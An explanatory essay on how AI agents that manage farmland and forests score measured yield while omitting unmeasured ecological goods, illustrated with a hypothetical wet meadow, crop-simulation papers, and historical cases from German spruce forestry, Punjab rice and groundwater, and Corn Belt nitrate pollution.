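# How an AI Land-Management Agent Should Weigh Measured Yield Against Unmeasured Ecological Goods

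## What a land-management agent decides and what its yield figure leaves out

A land-management agent is an AI system that chooses or carries out actions on farmland or forest over time, such as sowing, fertilising, irrigating, spraying, felling trees and laying drains, with or without a person approving each one. Some agents send advice to a farmer's phone, while others drive machines. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) describes a Kentucky farmer whose driverless equipment plants 2,000 acres of row crops. *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (Mark, 2026) describes a kit from the machinery maker Agco that plans and carries out a simple field task with little human input.

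Owners and developers usually judge such an agent by its measured yield, the output that counts towards its score, such as tonnes of grain, cubic metres of timber or profit. Land also provides ecological goods, which are benefits or valued features of living land other than its saleable output, such as soil fertility, clean water and wildlife. An ecological good is unmeasured when the agent's data or objective has no reliable figure for it, though someone could often obtain one with enough time and money.

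A hypothetical farm illustrates the difficulty. It has 200 hectares of arable land and a 5-hectare wet meadow at its low end. A stream runs past the meadow, and a village downstream drinks from a well near the stream. The farmer is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. The villagers are affected parties, people who bear the effects of the agent's decisions but are not its principals. One winter the agent proposes draining the meadow to grow wheat.

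### One growing season as a loop

An agent on this farm would repeat five steps all season: sense the state of the field, predict what each possible action would do, choose one, act, and receive a score. *AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) prints the full text that a language model receives when it manages a simulated crop this way, and the paper's potato season shows each step.

The model makes a decision every ten days over a 180-day season. On day 140 it receives the crop's growth stage and tuber weight, the nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium available in the soil, the moisture around the roots, the total of everything applied so far, and the weather. It then writes a few sentences of reasoning, which serve as the system's prediction. Soil potassium is down to 0.011 kilograms per hectare, and the prediction is that this limits the crop most.

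Other designs hand prediction to a physical model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mímir*, describe an irrigation agent that forecasts soil water from a simple balance:

S(next) = S + P + I − ET − D

Here S is water stored in the root zone, P is rain, I is irrigation, ET is water that soil and plants give off to the air, and D is water that drains away. A language model proposes an amount of irrigation, and a program calculates the effect before any valve opens.

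In the potato field, the model can do nothing, spread 20 to 80 kilograms per hectare of one of three nutrients, or irrigate with 5 to 20 centimetres of water. It picks 40 kilograms of potassium. The simulator then moves the crop forward ten days, and the loop starts again. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) runs a similar loop over a simulated wheat season of 241 days. It points out that farming is a hard test for an agent because nobody can take fertiliser or water back once it is on the field, and the yield only becomes known at harvest.

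The score for the potato season is

profit = Y − 3.5N − 5.5P − 2.25K − 0.5W

where Y is the final tuber weight in kilograms per hectare, N, P and K are the kilograms of each nutrient applied per hectare, and W is centimetres of irrigation. Costs are in kilograms of crop, so the two sides subtract directly. The 40 kilograms of potassium cost 90 kilograms of tubers per hectare, and the application pays only if it adds more than that to the harvest.

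A formula of this kind is a reward function. It scores an agent's results, and the agent learns or plans to maximise that score. It is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The farmer may well want land fit to hand on to a daughter, and one season's profit is only a rough measure of that. The potato formula has no term for soil life, wildlife or the quality of water leaving the field. These omissions come from the choice of objective rather than a limit of the software, since Gui and colleagues also provide objectives that penalise heavy use of water or nutrients.

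The score can omit even ecological quantities that the agent observes. In a second task from Gui and colleagues, the agent plans a 19-year rotation of maize and soybean, choosing a crop and a planting week each year. Its readings include the nitrogen lost to the air as ammonia and as nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. Its score is gross revenue, yield times price, so those losses affect the score only by reducing a later harvest.

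More often the reading is missing too. Kaushik and colleagues give every agent in their wheat trial the same fifteen variables. One agent, trained by repeated trial and scoring, applied 554 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare and grew 5,976 kilograms of wheat. A group of language-model agents with no such training applied 68 kilograms and grew 4,152. The fifteen variables include the total nitrogen applied but not how much left the field, so no one could tell from them how either season would have affected a village well.

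Developers can add the missing term to the reward. *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection* (2026) uses a reward that subtracts fertiliser, irrigation and a penalty for nitrate leaching, in which water washes nitrogen out of the soil. An agent with such a penalty will still accept more leaching if the yield gain is large enough. A constraint, by contrast, is a limit the agent must respect however much yield it would gain by crossing it. Mímir has a constraint that caps irrigation at the water the soil can hold, minus the water it already holds and the rain it is about to absorb. A program cuts back any larger amount before it reaches the field.

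The menus in these simulations are short. An agent with the run of a farm or forest could face decisions of very different weight:

| Decision | What the agent chooses | How often it comes up | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Crop, variety, planting date | Once or twice a year | Mostly one season |
| Fertiliser | Nutrient, dose, place | Several times a season | Weeks to years |
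| Water | Depth and timing | Daily or weekly in dry spells | Days to weeks |
| Spraying | Product, dose, area | When weeds or pests appear | Days to years, depending on the product |
| Felling | Which trees, and when | Every few years or decades | Decades |
| Drainage | Where to lay pipes or cut ditches | Perhaps once in a generation | Decades, sometimes for good |

The loop corrects mistakes best when their effects appear quickly. If an agent irrigates too little in June, it gets a drier reading a few days later and can make up the difference. If it drains a meadow, it gets a wheat harvest the next summer, but a change in the village well might take years to appear and would be recorded by somebody else.

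### Advising, acting with approval, acting alone

The harm a bad choice can do depends partly on who has to agree to it. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, divides farm automation into three functions: diagnosis, decision-making and performing. An advisory app that reads satellite images helps with the first and leaves the work to people. A robot that finds weeds and sprays them does all three.

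Engineers have graded machines by their independence for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, each named after the user's role. An operator directs all the work, a collaborator shares it, a consultant gives guidance while the agent leads, an approver signs off on particular steps, and an observer only watches. No-Till Farmer's *Know what you want when it comes to autonomy* presents a similar scheme from University of Illinois researchers for field robots, also based on how much interaction the user should expect.

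The meadow case needs only three positions on this scale. An agent that advises recommends draining the meadow, and the farmer decides whether to call a contractor. An agent that acts with approval drafts the contractor's order and waits for the farmer to approve it. An agent that acts alone places the order, and the farmer finds it in a log. At Feng and colleagues' highest level, the user has only the log and an emergency off-switch.

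Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent may still have to ask before each step. The level can also vary by task, so a farmer could let the agent irrigate on its own but insist on approving any drainage.

User approval is weaker protection than it sounds. Feng and colleagues list two unsolved problems: users who lose interest may approve without looking, and an agent told to ask before consequential actions may fail to recognise them. A farmer who has tapped "yes" to irrigation messages all summer could easily do the same with a drainage order, particularly if it arrives in the same format with a profit estimate attached.

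Approval also does not make a mistake repairable. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which the design determines, from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself. An action on land is irreversible if nobody can undo its ecological effect within a human lifetime or at a bearable cost. Drainage is at least close to irreversible. A contractor can dig out the pipes in a week, but that does not bring back the plants. Dasgupta (2021), in *The Economics of Biodiversity*, a review for the British Treasury, remarks that nobody can restore a wetland overnight, and that conserving nature typically costs less than restoring it after damage.

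### Why a good has no figure

Suppose the meadow takes up nitrate from water draining off the fields, shelters bees that visit the farm's bean crop, and has a rare orchid growing in it. None of this appears in the agent's data, and the reasons vary.

Some goods change too slowly to show up in a single harvest's yield. Soil structure, the arrangement of crumbs and pores that lets in air and water, can decline over many years, but the agent is scored at each harvest. Weather is likely to hide the effect of one year's change.

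Others are too dispersed for any single sensor to cover, like the bees, which nest in hedges and banks over a wide area. Dasgupta describes many natural processes as mobile, silent and invisible, and says soil combines all three properties.

The nitrate is in a well off the property. The village may test its water regularly and have years of good figures, but the agent has no access to the village's files. This gap is probably the easiest to close.

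Soil life is costly to sample. A gram of soil may hold as many as 10 billion bacterial cells, according to Dasgupta, and biologists have named only about 2 million of the 8 to 20 million or more species whose cells have a nucleus. Even for soil chemistry, existing datasets are too small and scattered to track nutrients across space and time, according to a research programme set out by the Center for Digital Agriculture at the University of Illinois.

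The orchid is different because it is easy to count. A botanist could walk the meadow in June and report 140 flowering stems. The count does not measure how much losing them would matter, and some people would deny that any quantity could. In *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment*, written for the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES, Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues (2022) accept that some values are difficult to add together and recommend that groups deliberate about them instead.

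Better sensors would help measure the bees and the soil, and a data-sharing agreement would help with the well, but neither would settle what the orchid is worth. A lack of methods is often not the obstacle, since Pascual and colleagues count more than 50 ways of assessing nature's values, yet fewer than 5 per cent of published valuation studies report that anyone used the results in a policy decision.

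### Who loses when the good declines

If soil structure or pollinators decline, the farmer's own later harvests suffer, so a score that covers enough years will include at least part of the loss. In the 19-year rotation, for example, soybean adds nitrogen to the soil, which benefits the following maize. An agent scored on the whole rotation therefore has a reason to plant soybean in a year when maize would earn more, while an agent scored on one season does not.

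The benefit of clean water, however, goes to the village, so the farmer's profit would leave it out even if the agent were scored over fifty years. This is an externality, which Dasgupta defines as the unaccounted consequences of our actions for others. The farmer has no practical way to charge for the filtering, because the water runs downhill whether the village pays or not. The service therefore earns nothing and has no market price for the agent to look up. If nitrate in the well did rise, the village might struggle to show which farm it came from.

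Some people also value goods for their own sake. Pascual and colleagues call a value instrumental when nature is a means to an end and intrinsic when it holds independently of people. They add relational values, which come from the meaning of people's connection to a place. For example, a family that has mown the meadow for four generations may mind its loss for reasons unrelated to bees or water. According to Scimex's *Failure to value nature properly has led to the global biodiversity crisis*, a news item on the IPBES assessment, 74 per cent of valuation studies focused on instrumental values, 20 per cent on intrinsic values and 6 per cent on relational ones. A developer looking for published figures to put into an agent will therefore find mostly instrumental values.

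### A number on one side

The proposal the farmer receives therefore states an expected profit from wheat, but it leaves out the unmeasured ecological goods or, at best, describes them in a few lines.

Suppose that draining the meadow would change measured yield by M and all the ecological goods together by E. Draining is worthwhile if M + E is greater than zero. The agent calculates only M, which has the same effect as setting E to zero. E is very unlikely to be zero for a meadow that cleans a village's drinking water. Using a single E also assumes that bees, well water and an orchid can be added together, which people who believe the orchid has value in itself may reject.

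Refusing every such proposal would not solve the problem either. Ploughing, sowing and cutting hay all alter something that nobody has measured, so an agent that treated every missing measurement as a veto would do no farming. The wheat provides income for the farmer and food for someone else, and the meadow might turn out to filter very little. The agent therefore needs a way to decide when only one side of the comparison has a number.

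## What forestry and farming lost when one output was maximised

Officials and farmers had to weigh measured output against unmeasured goods long before AI agents existed, and some of their choices have been in effect for generations. Three examples are timber in the German states from the late eighteenth century, grain in the Indian state of Punjab from the 1960s, and maize in the American Midwest from the 1940s. All three programmes greatly increased the output they targeted. The forestry case is the best known, but measurements from the forests contradict parts of the usual account.

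### Counting trees in Prussia and Saxony

Between about 1765 and 1800, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much wood, and therefore how much revenue, a state forest could supply every year without running out. Under the older method, foresters divided a forest into equal plots, one for each year the trees took to mature, and felled one plot a year. The amount of wood varied from plot to plot, so revenue was hard to plan.

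The forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann tried a count instead. Assistants walked side by side through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree, and tagged every tree with the matching nail. They then used the number of nails left in the boxes to work out how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians calculated the volume of saleable wood in a standard tree (*Normalbaum*) of each size and checked the results against real trees. Their tables listed volume by size and age under normal growing conditions. An official could use a count and a table to estimate the timber in a whole forest from a desk.

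The tables covered none of the forest's other uses, such as grazing and gathering leaf fodder, fruit, resin and bark for tanning. Some foresters wrote about the forest's protective and recreational uses, according to Pretzsch (2005), in *Diversity and Productivity in Forests*, but the planning rules left them out. Many foresters believed that a steady supply of timber would automatically secure every other function of the forest.

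Foresters then changed the forest to suit the tables. They cleared old mixed woodland, planted rows of spruce or pine that were all the same age, and removed undergrowth and dead wood. Two founders of the discipline disagreed from the start about single-species stands. In 1804, Georg Ludwig Hartig recommended converting every mixture of conifers and broadleaved trees into pure stands, arguing that one kind of tree held back the other. In 1828, Heinrich Cotta called the preference for pure stands an old and harmful prejudice, and argued that insects and storms did less damage in mixtures. Neither had the long-running measurements that could have settled the matter, as the first research stations opened only in the 1870s.

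By then, overcutting, grazing and the raking of fallen leaves had badly degraded many German forests (Axer, Kluckow and Wagner, 2022, *Evaluation of a Restoration Approach After One Century*). Conifers were easier than beech to establish on bare, frosty clearings, and the gain in timber was large. In Pretzsch's comparison of yield tables, pure stands of spruce and Douglas fir produce two to four times as much dry wood by age 50 as other commercial species.

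How much the extra wood mattered depends on how short wood had been. Foresters long justified the new methods by citing a wood famine, the *Holznot*, that German officials had complained of since the sixteenth century. In the 1980s the historian Joachim Radkau questioned whether there had been a general shortage. He argued that the complaints gave states a reason to push out villagers who grazed animals or gathered resin, in favour of customers who paid more. Rolf Peter Sieferle and other historians disagreed. Their dispute does not affect how much the spruce grew, but it leaves uncertain whether spruce rescued the country from a shortage.

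Villagers felt the losses first, since a dense spruce plantation offered little grazing, food or fodder. For generations they had also raked leaves for animal bedding, which carried nutrients out of the forest, so ending the practice probably helped the soil even though it hurt the people who depended on it.

Damage to the forest itself took far longer to appear. Storms and insects repeatedly hit the large even-aged stands during the nineteenth century, and by the 1890s foresters such as Karl Gayer were arguing for mixed forests. Reports of poor growth in second and third generations of spruce followed in the 1920s. Asked about the profession's caution in *An Interview with Richard P. Plochmann* (Maunder and Mason, 1969), the Munich forester said that the average German rotation, the time from planting to felling, was around 100 years and that one mistake in that time may ruin the result.

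### A land value made only of timber

In 1849 the forester Martin Faustmann published a method for working out what a piece of bare forest land is worth. In modern notation, the value of a hectare is

V = (R·e^(−rT) − c) / (1 − e^(−rT))

where

- R is the income from selling the timber, after the cost of felling;
- T is the age in years at which the owner fells the stand;
- c is the cost of planting;
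- r is the yearly interest rate;
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718.

The term e^(−rT) converts money that arrives in T years into its value today. The numerator is therefore the value of one crop, for which the owner pays c now and collects R after T years. The owner starts over after each felling, so a second crop adds the same value T years later, a third after 2T years, and so on. Dividing by 1 − e^(−rT) adds up this endless series.

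The income R rises as the trees age, and the owner looks for the felling age that maximises V. Suppose planting costs €2,000 a hectare and the timber would bring €30,000 at 80 years or €50,000 at 120. At 2 per cent interest, the land is worth about €5,080 if the owner fells at 80 but only €2,790 at 120. At 0.5 per cent, felling at 120 makes the land worth more, about €56,400 compared with €54,900 at 80. The interest rate can therefore determine how old a forest gets, although it is unrelated to anything living there.

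The formula includes only the income and costs of timber, leaving out water, wildlife and grazing. It also uses the same R for every future crop, which assumes that soil never wears out and storms never come. An owner could add storm risk fairly easily, because a constant yearly chance of losing the stand works much like a higher interest rate, but that correction favours felling even earlier.

Calculations of this kind supported what German foresters called soil rent theory, which held that land and standing timber should earn interest like any other capital. Perry (1998), in *The Scientific Basis of Forestry*, describes how the theory favoured fast-growing, valuable species, mostly Norway spruce, and rotations much shorter than a forest's natural lifespan. The opposing "forest rent" school rejected the interest charges. Perry quotes Plochmann's judgement that soil rent was an ideal planning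 tool, since foresters could use it to work out which species and felling age would pay best on any site.

The American economist Richard Hartman added the missing services in 1976. In the same notation, Hartman's version is

V = (R·e^(−rT) − c + A) / (1 − e^(−rT)), with A = ∫₀ᵀ F(t)·e^(−rt) dt

Here F(t) is the yearly value of the services a standing forest provides at age t, such as recreation, wildlife or flood control. The integral adds up those values over one rotation, each converted into today's money.

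The felling decision depends on how F changes with the forest's age. If a forest provides the same services at every age, they add F/r to the land's value for any T, so the best felling age doesn't change. If old trees provide more than young ones, the owner has more reason to wait. In the example above, suppose the services are worth nothing until year 80 and a fixed sum every year after that. At 2 per cent interest, felling at 120 becomes the better choice once that sum exceeds about €375 per hectare a year. Hartman showed that if the services are valuable enough, the owner should never fell.

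Hartman's formula corrects the objective in theory, but using it requires a monetary value for F at every age of the forest. A forester in 1849 could look up the price of a spruce log but had no price for a spring or a woodpecker.

### Did later generations of spruce grow worse?

The political scientist James Scott published the most widely read account of this history in 1998. In Scott's account, the first spruce crop grew so well because it drew on fertility that the old mixed forest had built up over centuries. Once that fertility was used up, growth fell steeply, and monocultures also suffered more from pests, storms and disease. Scott treats the forest as a model of what happens when a powerful institution reshapes something complicated around one product.

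Scott takes the figure of a 20 to 30 per cent decline from Plochmann, who wrote about German forestry for an American audience in 1968. Plochmann reported that pure spruce dropped by one or two site classes, the grades foresters use for how well land grows trees, over two or three generations. Plochmann called this a well-known and frequently observed fact and equated it with a production loss of that size. The passage Scott quotes includes no named plots or measurements.

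In 1923 the yield scientist Eilhard Wiedemann reported that large areas of second- and third-generation spruce in Saxony were growing poorly and looked unhealthy. Researchers blamed insects, air pollution, monoculture and intensive management in turn. Evans concludes in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry* that much of the trouble came from planting spruce on unsuitable sites. FAO's *Evidence of productivity changes* adds that later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem. It also notes that people usually compared successive crops because something had already gone wrong, so the older records may over-represent problem areas.

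The longest growth records show growth accelerating instead. *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2014) uses 36 spruce plots and 22 beech plots, some of which foresters have surveyed since the 1870s. Whole spruce stands gained volume 10 per cent faster in 2000 than in 1960, and beech stands 30 per cent faster. Many of the records cover successive stands on the same site, so a general loss of a fifth or more every few generations of spruce should be visible in them, but it is not.

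The soil may still have been harmed. Over the twentieth century the growing season lengthened, carbon dioxide rose, and the nitrogen falling from the air onto Central European land increased from about 2.5 to more than 9 kilograms per hectare a year. These changes have in effect fertilised the spruce, which could hide a decline in the soil's own fertility. The wood has also become less dense, so growth in volume overstates growth in mass.

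More direct evidence comes from the soil. Studies reviewed by Axer and colleagues found that topsoil under spruce and pine became more acidic, undecomposed litter piled up, and some nutrients became less available to plants. In the 1920s, foresters in Saxony's Ore Mountains tried to remedy this by planting circles of beech, 10 to 25 metres across, inside spruce stands at intervals of 40 to 50 metres. Almost a century later, Axer and colleagues measured the humus at 41 points along each of four lines running through such groups. The most biologically active humus lay inside the beech circles. Young beech had spread up to 69 metres, and the benefit to the humus reached about 40 metres from the circles' centres, which confirmed the spacing the foresters had guessed.

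Elsewhere, how people treated the land between crops mattered at least as much as the species. Evans reports that second crops of pine in South Australia grew about 30 per cent less than the first because workers cleared away organic matter and let grass invade. Foresters changed these practices, and the decline disappeared within about three decades. In Swaziland, most of a large pine monoculture showed no decline over three rotations. Growth of Chinese fir fell by around 10 per cent in the second rotation and by up to a further 40 per cent in the third, on land where people removed almost everything that grew. Monoculture alone does not reliably exhaust soil, and losses on one country's worst sites are a poor guide to losses in another country.

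Mixtures do not always outgrow pure stands either. Pretzsch compared 100-year-old stands of pure spruce and spruce-beech mixtures at nine experimental areas in Germany. On cool, wet, acid sites that suit spruce, adding beech cut production to as little as 70 per cent of the pure spruce level. On warm, limy sites that suit beech, the mixture produced up to 130 per cent of that level. In every case, the mixture's production fell between that of pure spruce and pure beech. Some other pairs produce more together than either species would alone, such as larch and spruce in the Austrian mountains, where the larch lets light through to the spruce below.

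So a forester who chose pure spruce for a good spruce site was right about the quantity of wood, provided that the stand survived. Researchers abandoned plots wrecked by storms or beetles and kept measuring the intact ones, so Pretzsch warns that the comparisons apply only to normal conditions. The later study of growth since 1870 also excludes damaged plots.

Stand failures could cancel out the higher yield of pure stands. Pretzsch gives an example in which pure spruce produces 800 tonnes of dry wood per hectare and an even mixture with beech produces 640. If one pure stand in five failed completely and no mixed stand did, average production would be the same. Real mixtures also fail sometimes, and owners can sell some damaged timber, but nobody can tell from a record of surviving stands which would produce more in a given forest once failures are counted.

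### Dead spruce since 2018

The German word *Waldsterben*, forest death, became common around 1980, when people feared that acid rain would kill forests across the country. Scott uses it for the collapse of simplified forests, but the public debate was mainly about air pollution. Sulphur from power stations did kill spruce on exposed ridges such as those of the Ore Mountains, but neither air pollution nor monoculture caused the feared nationwide dieback. According to Pretzsch and colleagues, the damage stayed within fairly limited highland areas, and lowland stands kept growing faster through those decades.

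Dry, hot summers from 2018 to 2020 weakened spruce, which has shallow roots, and bark beetles bred in the weakened trees. Frank Thonfeld and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center used satellite images to estimate that Germany lost tree cover on about 501,000 hectares, almost 5 per cent of its forest, between January 2018 and April 2021.

The result appears in Germany's fourth national forest inventory, for which about 100 teams measured more than 520,000 trees (Riedel, 2024, *Results of the 2022 National Forest Inventory*). Germany still has 11.5 million hectares of forest, which is older and more varied in structure than in 2012 but holds less wood and carbon than in 2017. Spruce stocks fell by 17 per cent in ten years to just over 1 billion cubic metres, and Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* forecasts that the supply will halve from 2050. The forest as a whole turned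 from a carbon sink into a carbon source. Oeko-Institut's *Earlier estimation of developments in the CO2 storage capacity of forests* attributes this mainly to the spruce losses and notes that broadleaved stands kept absorbing carbon between 2017 and 2022.

The volume of damaged timber has since dropped, from 34.8 million cubic metres in 2023 to 23.1 million in 2024 and 9.7 million in 2025, according to agriculture ministry figures in osna.fm's *Shifting German Forests*. Wetter summer weather helped, but the volume also fell because many of the older spruces had already died.

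The planters are only partly to blame for this. Owners planted spruce far beyond its natural range because they wanted its timber. *Sap flow and growth response of Norway spruce* gives an extreme case from the neighbouring Czech Republic, where spruce covers almost half the forest area but would naturally cover 11 per cent. Planting so much of one drought-sensitive species on warm, dry sites made a bad drought far more destructive. But nobody in 1850 could have forecast the climate of 2018, and broadleaved trees are now suffering too. Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Umwelt in BW* (2026) reported record thinning of tree crowns in Baden-Württemberg, with beech badly damaged, and Berger (2026), in *NRW-Zustandsbericht 2026*, reported heat and drought damage to beech and oak in North Rhine-Westphalia.

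Pure spruce produced more wood on many sites, and the well-known claim of a general decline of 20 to 30 per cent in later generations lacks support. The planters' more serious mistake was concentrating risk in one species. A mixed stand grows somewhat less in ordinary years, but it still has other trees when drought or beetles kill one species. In simulations by Pretzsch and a colleague, warming of 2°C with 10 per cent less rain cut spruce growth on one Bavarian site by over 10 per cent, and replacing 30 per cent of the spruce with beech could make up the loss.

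Germany had begun to act on this well before 2018. Perry notes that state forests started returning to mixtures in the 1960s. After storms flattened large areas of spruce in the early 1990s, public money funded further conversion, according to the inventory's website, Bundeswaldinventur. Mixed forest now covers 79 per cent of the forest area, according to Timber-Online's *The state of things in Germany's forests* (2024). But spruce stands planted in 1950 were still spruce when the drought arrived.

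### Grain and groundwater in Punjab

India's government had an urgent reason to focus on grain output in the 1960s, because harvests failed in 1965 and 1966 and the country depended on American wheat. Officials chose Punjab, which already had canals, as a main site for what became known as the Green Revolution.

Farmers in Punjab received new short-stemmed wheat and rice varieties that could carry heavy heads of grain without toppling. The government subsidised fertiliser and promised to buy wheat and rice at prices it announced in advance. Rice had been a minor crop in the state, covering a little over 200,000 hectares in 1960. It now covers around 3 million. Wheat yields rose from just over 1 tonne per hectare to about 5. Punjab has 1.5 per cent of India's land, but in recent years it has supplied roughly a fifth of the rice and more than a third of the wheat that the government buys for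 its public food stocks. This was a very large benefit to a country that had recently feared famine.

Rice growing in Punjab has drawn heavily on groundwater. Farmers keep the fields flooded through some of the hottest weeks of the year, and wells supply the water that rain and canals don't. The state had about 190,000 tube wells in 1970 and has around 1.4 million today. For most of the period since 1997 it has given farmers free electricity, so an extra hour of pumping costs them nothing.

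In its 2024 assessment, India's Central Ground Water Board estimated that Punjab extracts about 157 per cent of the groundwater it could use each year without depleting its reserves, the highest rate of any Indian state. The board classed three-quarters of the state's assessment areas as over-exploited. *Satellite-based estimates of groundwater depletion in India* (Rodell et al., 2009) inferred changes in underground water from small changes in gravity measured by a pair of satellites. It estimated that Punjab, Haryana and Rajasthan together lost 109 cubic kilometres of groundwater between 2002 and 2008.

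Water tables in central Punjab were already falling in the 1970s and 1980s, within about twenty years of the new seeds' arrival. Rice grew as before because farmers whose wells ran dry drilled deeper ones and fitted stronger pumps. The loss first appeared as drilling debt, which weighs most on small farmers and is not recorded in yield statistics. The state's average water-table depth also hides the opposite problem in the south-west, where canal water has raised a salty water table and waterlogged some fields.

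Punjab's government responded in 2009 with a law to conserve groundwater, but did not account for the law's effect on air quality. The law stopped farmers from transplanting rice before 10 June, when evaporation is highest. Later planting delayed the harvest, which left farmers only a few weeks to clear the straw before sowing wheat, and most of them burned it. *Tradeoffs between groundwater conservation and air pollution from agricultural fires in northwest India* (Balwinder-Singh et al., 2019) estimated that the policy made the burning season's peak 39 per cent more intense and pushed it into November, when still air traps smoke over Delhi and the surrounding plain.

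A better planting date would not solve the main problem. Farmers grow rice because the government reliably buys it, and they would have no guaranteed price if they switched to maize or pulses. Half a century of investment in wells, mills and grain markets also now depends on rice, the crop that uses the most water.

### Maize, wells and the Gulf of Mexico

In the Corn Belt, the Midwestern states centred on Iowa and Illinois, farmers compare their results in bushels of maize per acre. Hybrid seed spread through the region in the 1930s. After the Second World War, factories that had made ammonia for explosives switched to making fertiliser, and nitrogen became cheap. Farmers replaced much of their pasture, oats and hay with maize and soybeans, and laid more underground pipes to drain the region's wet soils.

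According to the US Department of Agriculture, the average American maize yield rose from about 1.8 tonnes per hectare in 1940 to 11.3 in 2024. Breeding, machinery and denser planting all contributed, but none would have worked without nitrogen. Farmers now apply around 170 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare to a typical maize field. Because fertiliser costs little compared with the harvest it protects, many apply somewhat more than they expect the crop to need, in case a wet spring washes some away.

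Nitrate leaches from these fields in winter and spring, when no maize is growing to take it up, and drainage pipes carry it to ditches and streams within days. Some of it comes from the slow decay of organic matter in the prairie soil rather than from the current year's fertiliser, so using less fertiliser does not reduce the loss by the same amount.

Cities downstream have to remove the nitrate from their drinking water. American law limits nitrate in drinking water to 10 milligrams per litre, measured as nitrogen, because higher levels can stop an infant's blood from carrying enough oxygen. The water utility in Des Moines, Iowa, opened a nitrate removal plant in the early 1990s and later sued upstream drainage districts without success. In June 2025 nitrate in the city's two source rivers rose so high that the regional utility's treatment plants could not clean water fast enough, and the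 utility banned lawn watering for some 600,000 people. A scientific assessment commissioned by Polk County and published that summer traced about 80 per cent of the nitrate in those rivers to farming.

The nitrogen that the cities do not remove flows down the Mississippi to the Gulf of Mexico. There it feeds blooms of algae, which die and sink. Bacteria use up oxygen as they break down the algae, and a layer of lighter river water on top keeps fresh oxygen from mixing in. Fish and shrimp leave the area if they can, and slower animals on the seabed die. Richard Alexander and colleagues estimated in 2008 that maize and soybean fields supply 52 per cent of the nitrogen that reaches the Gulf from the river basin.

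Researchers have mapped the low-oxygen zone almost every summer since 1985. It covered about 11,400 square kilometres in July 2025, according to the US ocean agency NOAA, and the record, set in 2017, is about 22,700. The federal and state target is a five-year average below 5,000 by 2035. A small zone in one summer is weak evidence of progress, since its size depends heavily on spring rainfall upstream and on the wind in the days before the survey.

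The damage built up over roughly three decades, with the river's yearly nitrate load about tripling between 1955–1970 and 1980–1996. Recovery may take just as long. In *Legacy nitrogen may prevent achievement of water quality goals in the Gulf of Mexico* (2018), Kimberly Van Meter and colleagues modelled the nitrogen that has accumulated in the basin's soil and groundwater. They found that the Gulf would take decades to reach the target even if farms stopped losing nitrogen entirely.

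None of this has reduced the maize harvest. A spruce grower eventually loses trees and a Punjabi rice farmer has to pay for a deeper well, but an Iowa farmer could lose nitrogen from the fields for a whole career and notice only a modest fertiliser cost.

### Suppressing variation

The ecologists C. S. Holling and Gary Meffe offered a general explanation for such failures in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* (1996). They argue that when managers reduce a system's natural range of variation, the system loses resilience, its capacity to absorb a shock and keep working.

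In their account, an agency at first succeeds in steadying a fluctuating quantity, such as fires, insect numbers or river levels. It then concentrates on doing this more cheaply and pays less attention to the land around it. People build houses, mills and livelihoods that rely on the new stability. Meanwhile the ecosystem changes slowly, in ways nobody is tracking, until a disturbance it would once have absorbed causes a crisis. The standard example is fire suppression, where putting out every small fire lets dead wood build up and makes the fire that finally escapes far larger.

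Spruce plantations fit this account well. Foresters removed differences in age and species, sawmills came to depend on uniform logs, and then a single drought hit millions of similar trees. Punjab fits in part. Wells protect farmers from a poor monsoon, but each year of pumping uses up groundwater they would need in a worse one. The Corn Belt fits least well, because its main loss is pollution that reaches other people, and neither a more varied river nor a more resilient maize field would by itself have kept nitrate out of the drinking water.

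Holling and Meffe also chose their cases to illustrate a failure, which limits how well those cases can show that control usually ends badly. One long-lived counterexample, cited by Evans, is Broadbalk field at Rothamsted in England, where researchers have grown wheat since 1843. Even the unfertilised plot has kept producing a low but stable yield. Simplified land can last a long time where someone understands its limits. Holling and Meffe's advice to keep the kinds and ranges of natural variation that a system depends on is sound as a precaution, but a manager still has to find out which kinds those are.

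### Where an AI agent would differ

In each of the three cases, the counted output rose quickly, and whoever decided what to plant collected most of the gain. The losses came later and often fell on other people. Success also made the course harder to change, because mills, pumps and drains had been built for it and farm incomes had come to depend on it. A mathematical account can show why pursuing an objective that omits a good tends to deplete that good, but we also know from the history that the people in charge were often neither ignorant nor careless. Cotta, for example, warned about storms and insects when the planting had barely begun.

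An AI land-management agent would work under somewhat different conditions, because its methods can spread much faster. German forestry spread through schools, textbooks and civil servants over about a century, and a forester in one valley could ignore a circular from the capital. A software update can change how thousands of farms spread nitrogen overnight. If the new rule is wrong, all of those farms make the same mistake in the same season, and no neighbouring farm that does things differently is left for comparison. A developer can also withdraw a faulty fertiliser rule far faster than Germany can replace a spruce forest, but withdrawing the rule does not remove nitrogen that has already reached the groundwater.

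Faster computing also doesn't shorten the wait for evidence. An agent can simulate a thousand rotations in an afternoon, but its simulator includes only relationships that people have already measured and coded. The beech circles in the Ore Mountains took almost a hundred years to show results. Training data can also have the same gap as the forestry plots. An agent that learns from records of undamaged stands will overrate the species that grows fastest when nothing goes wrong.

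An agent's clearest advantage is the number of things it can monitor. Beckmann's assistants were limited by the number of nails they could carry, but an agent can combine data from satellite images, soil probes, wells and river gauges every day. It could notice a falling water table long before the rice suffers. It could also deliberately treat some fields differently so that its owner can compare the results.

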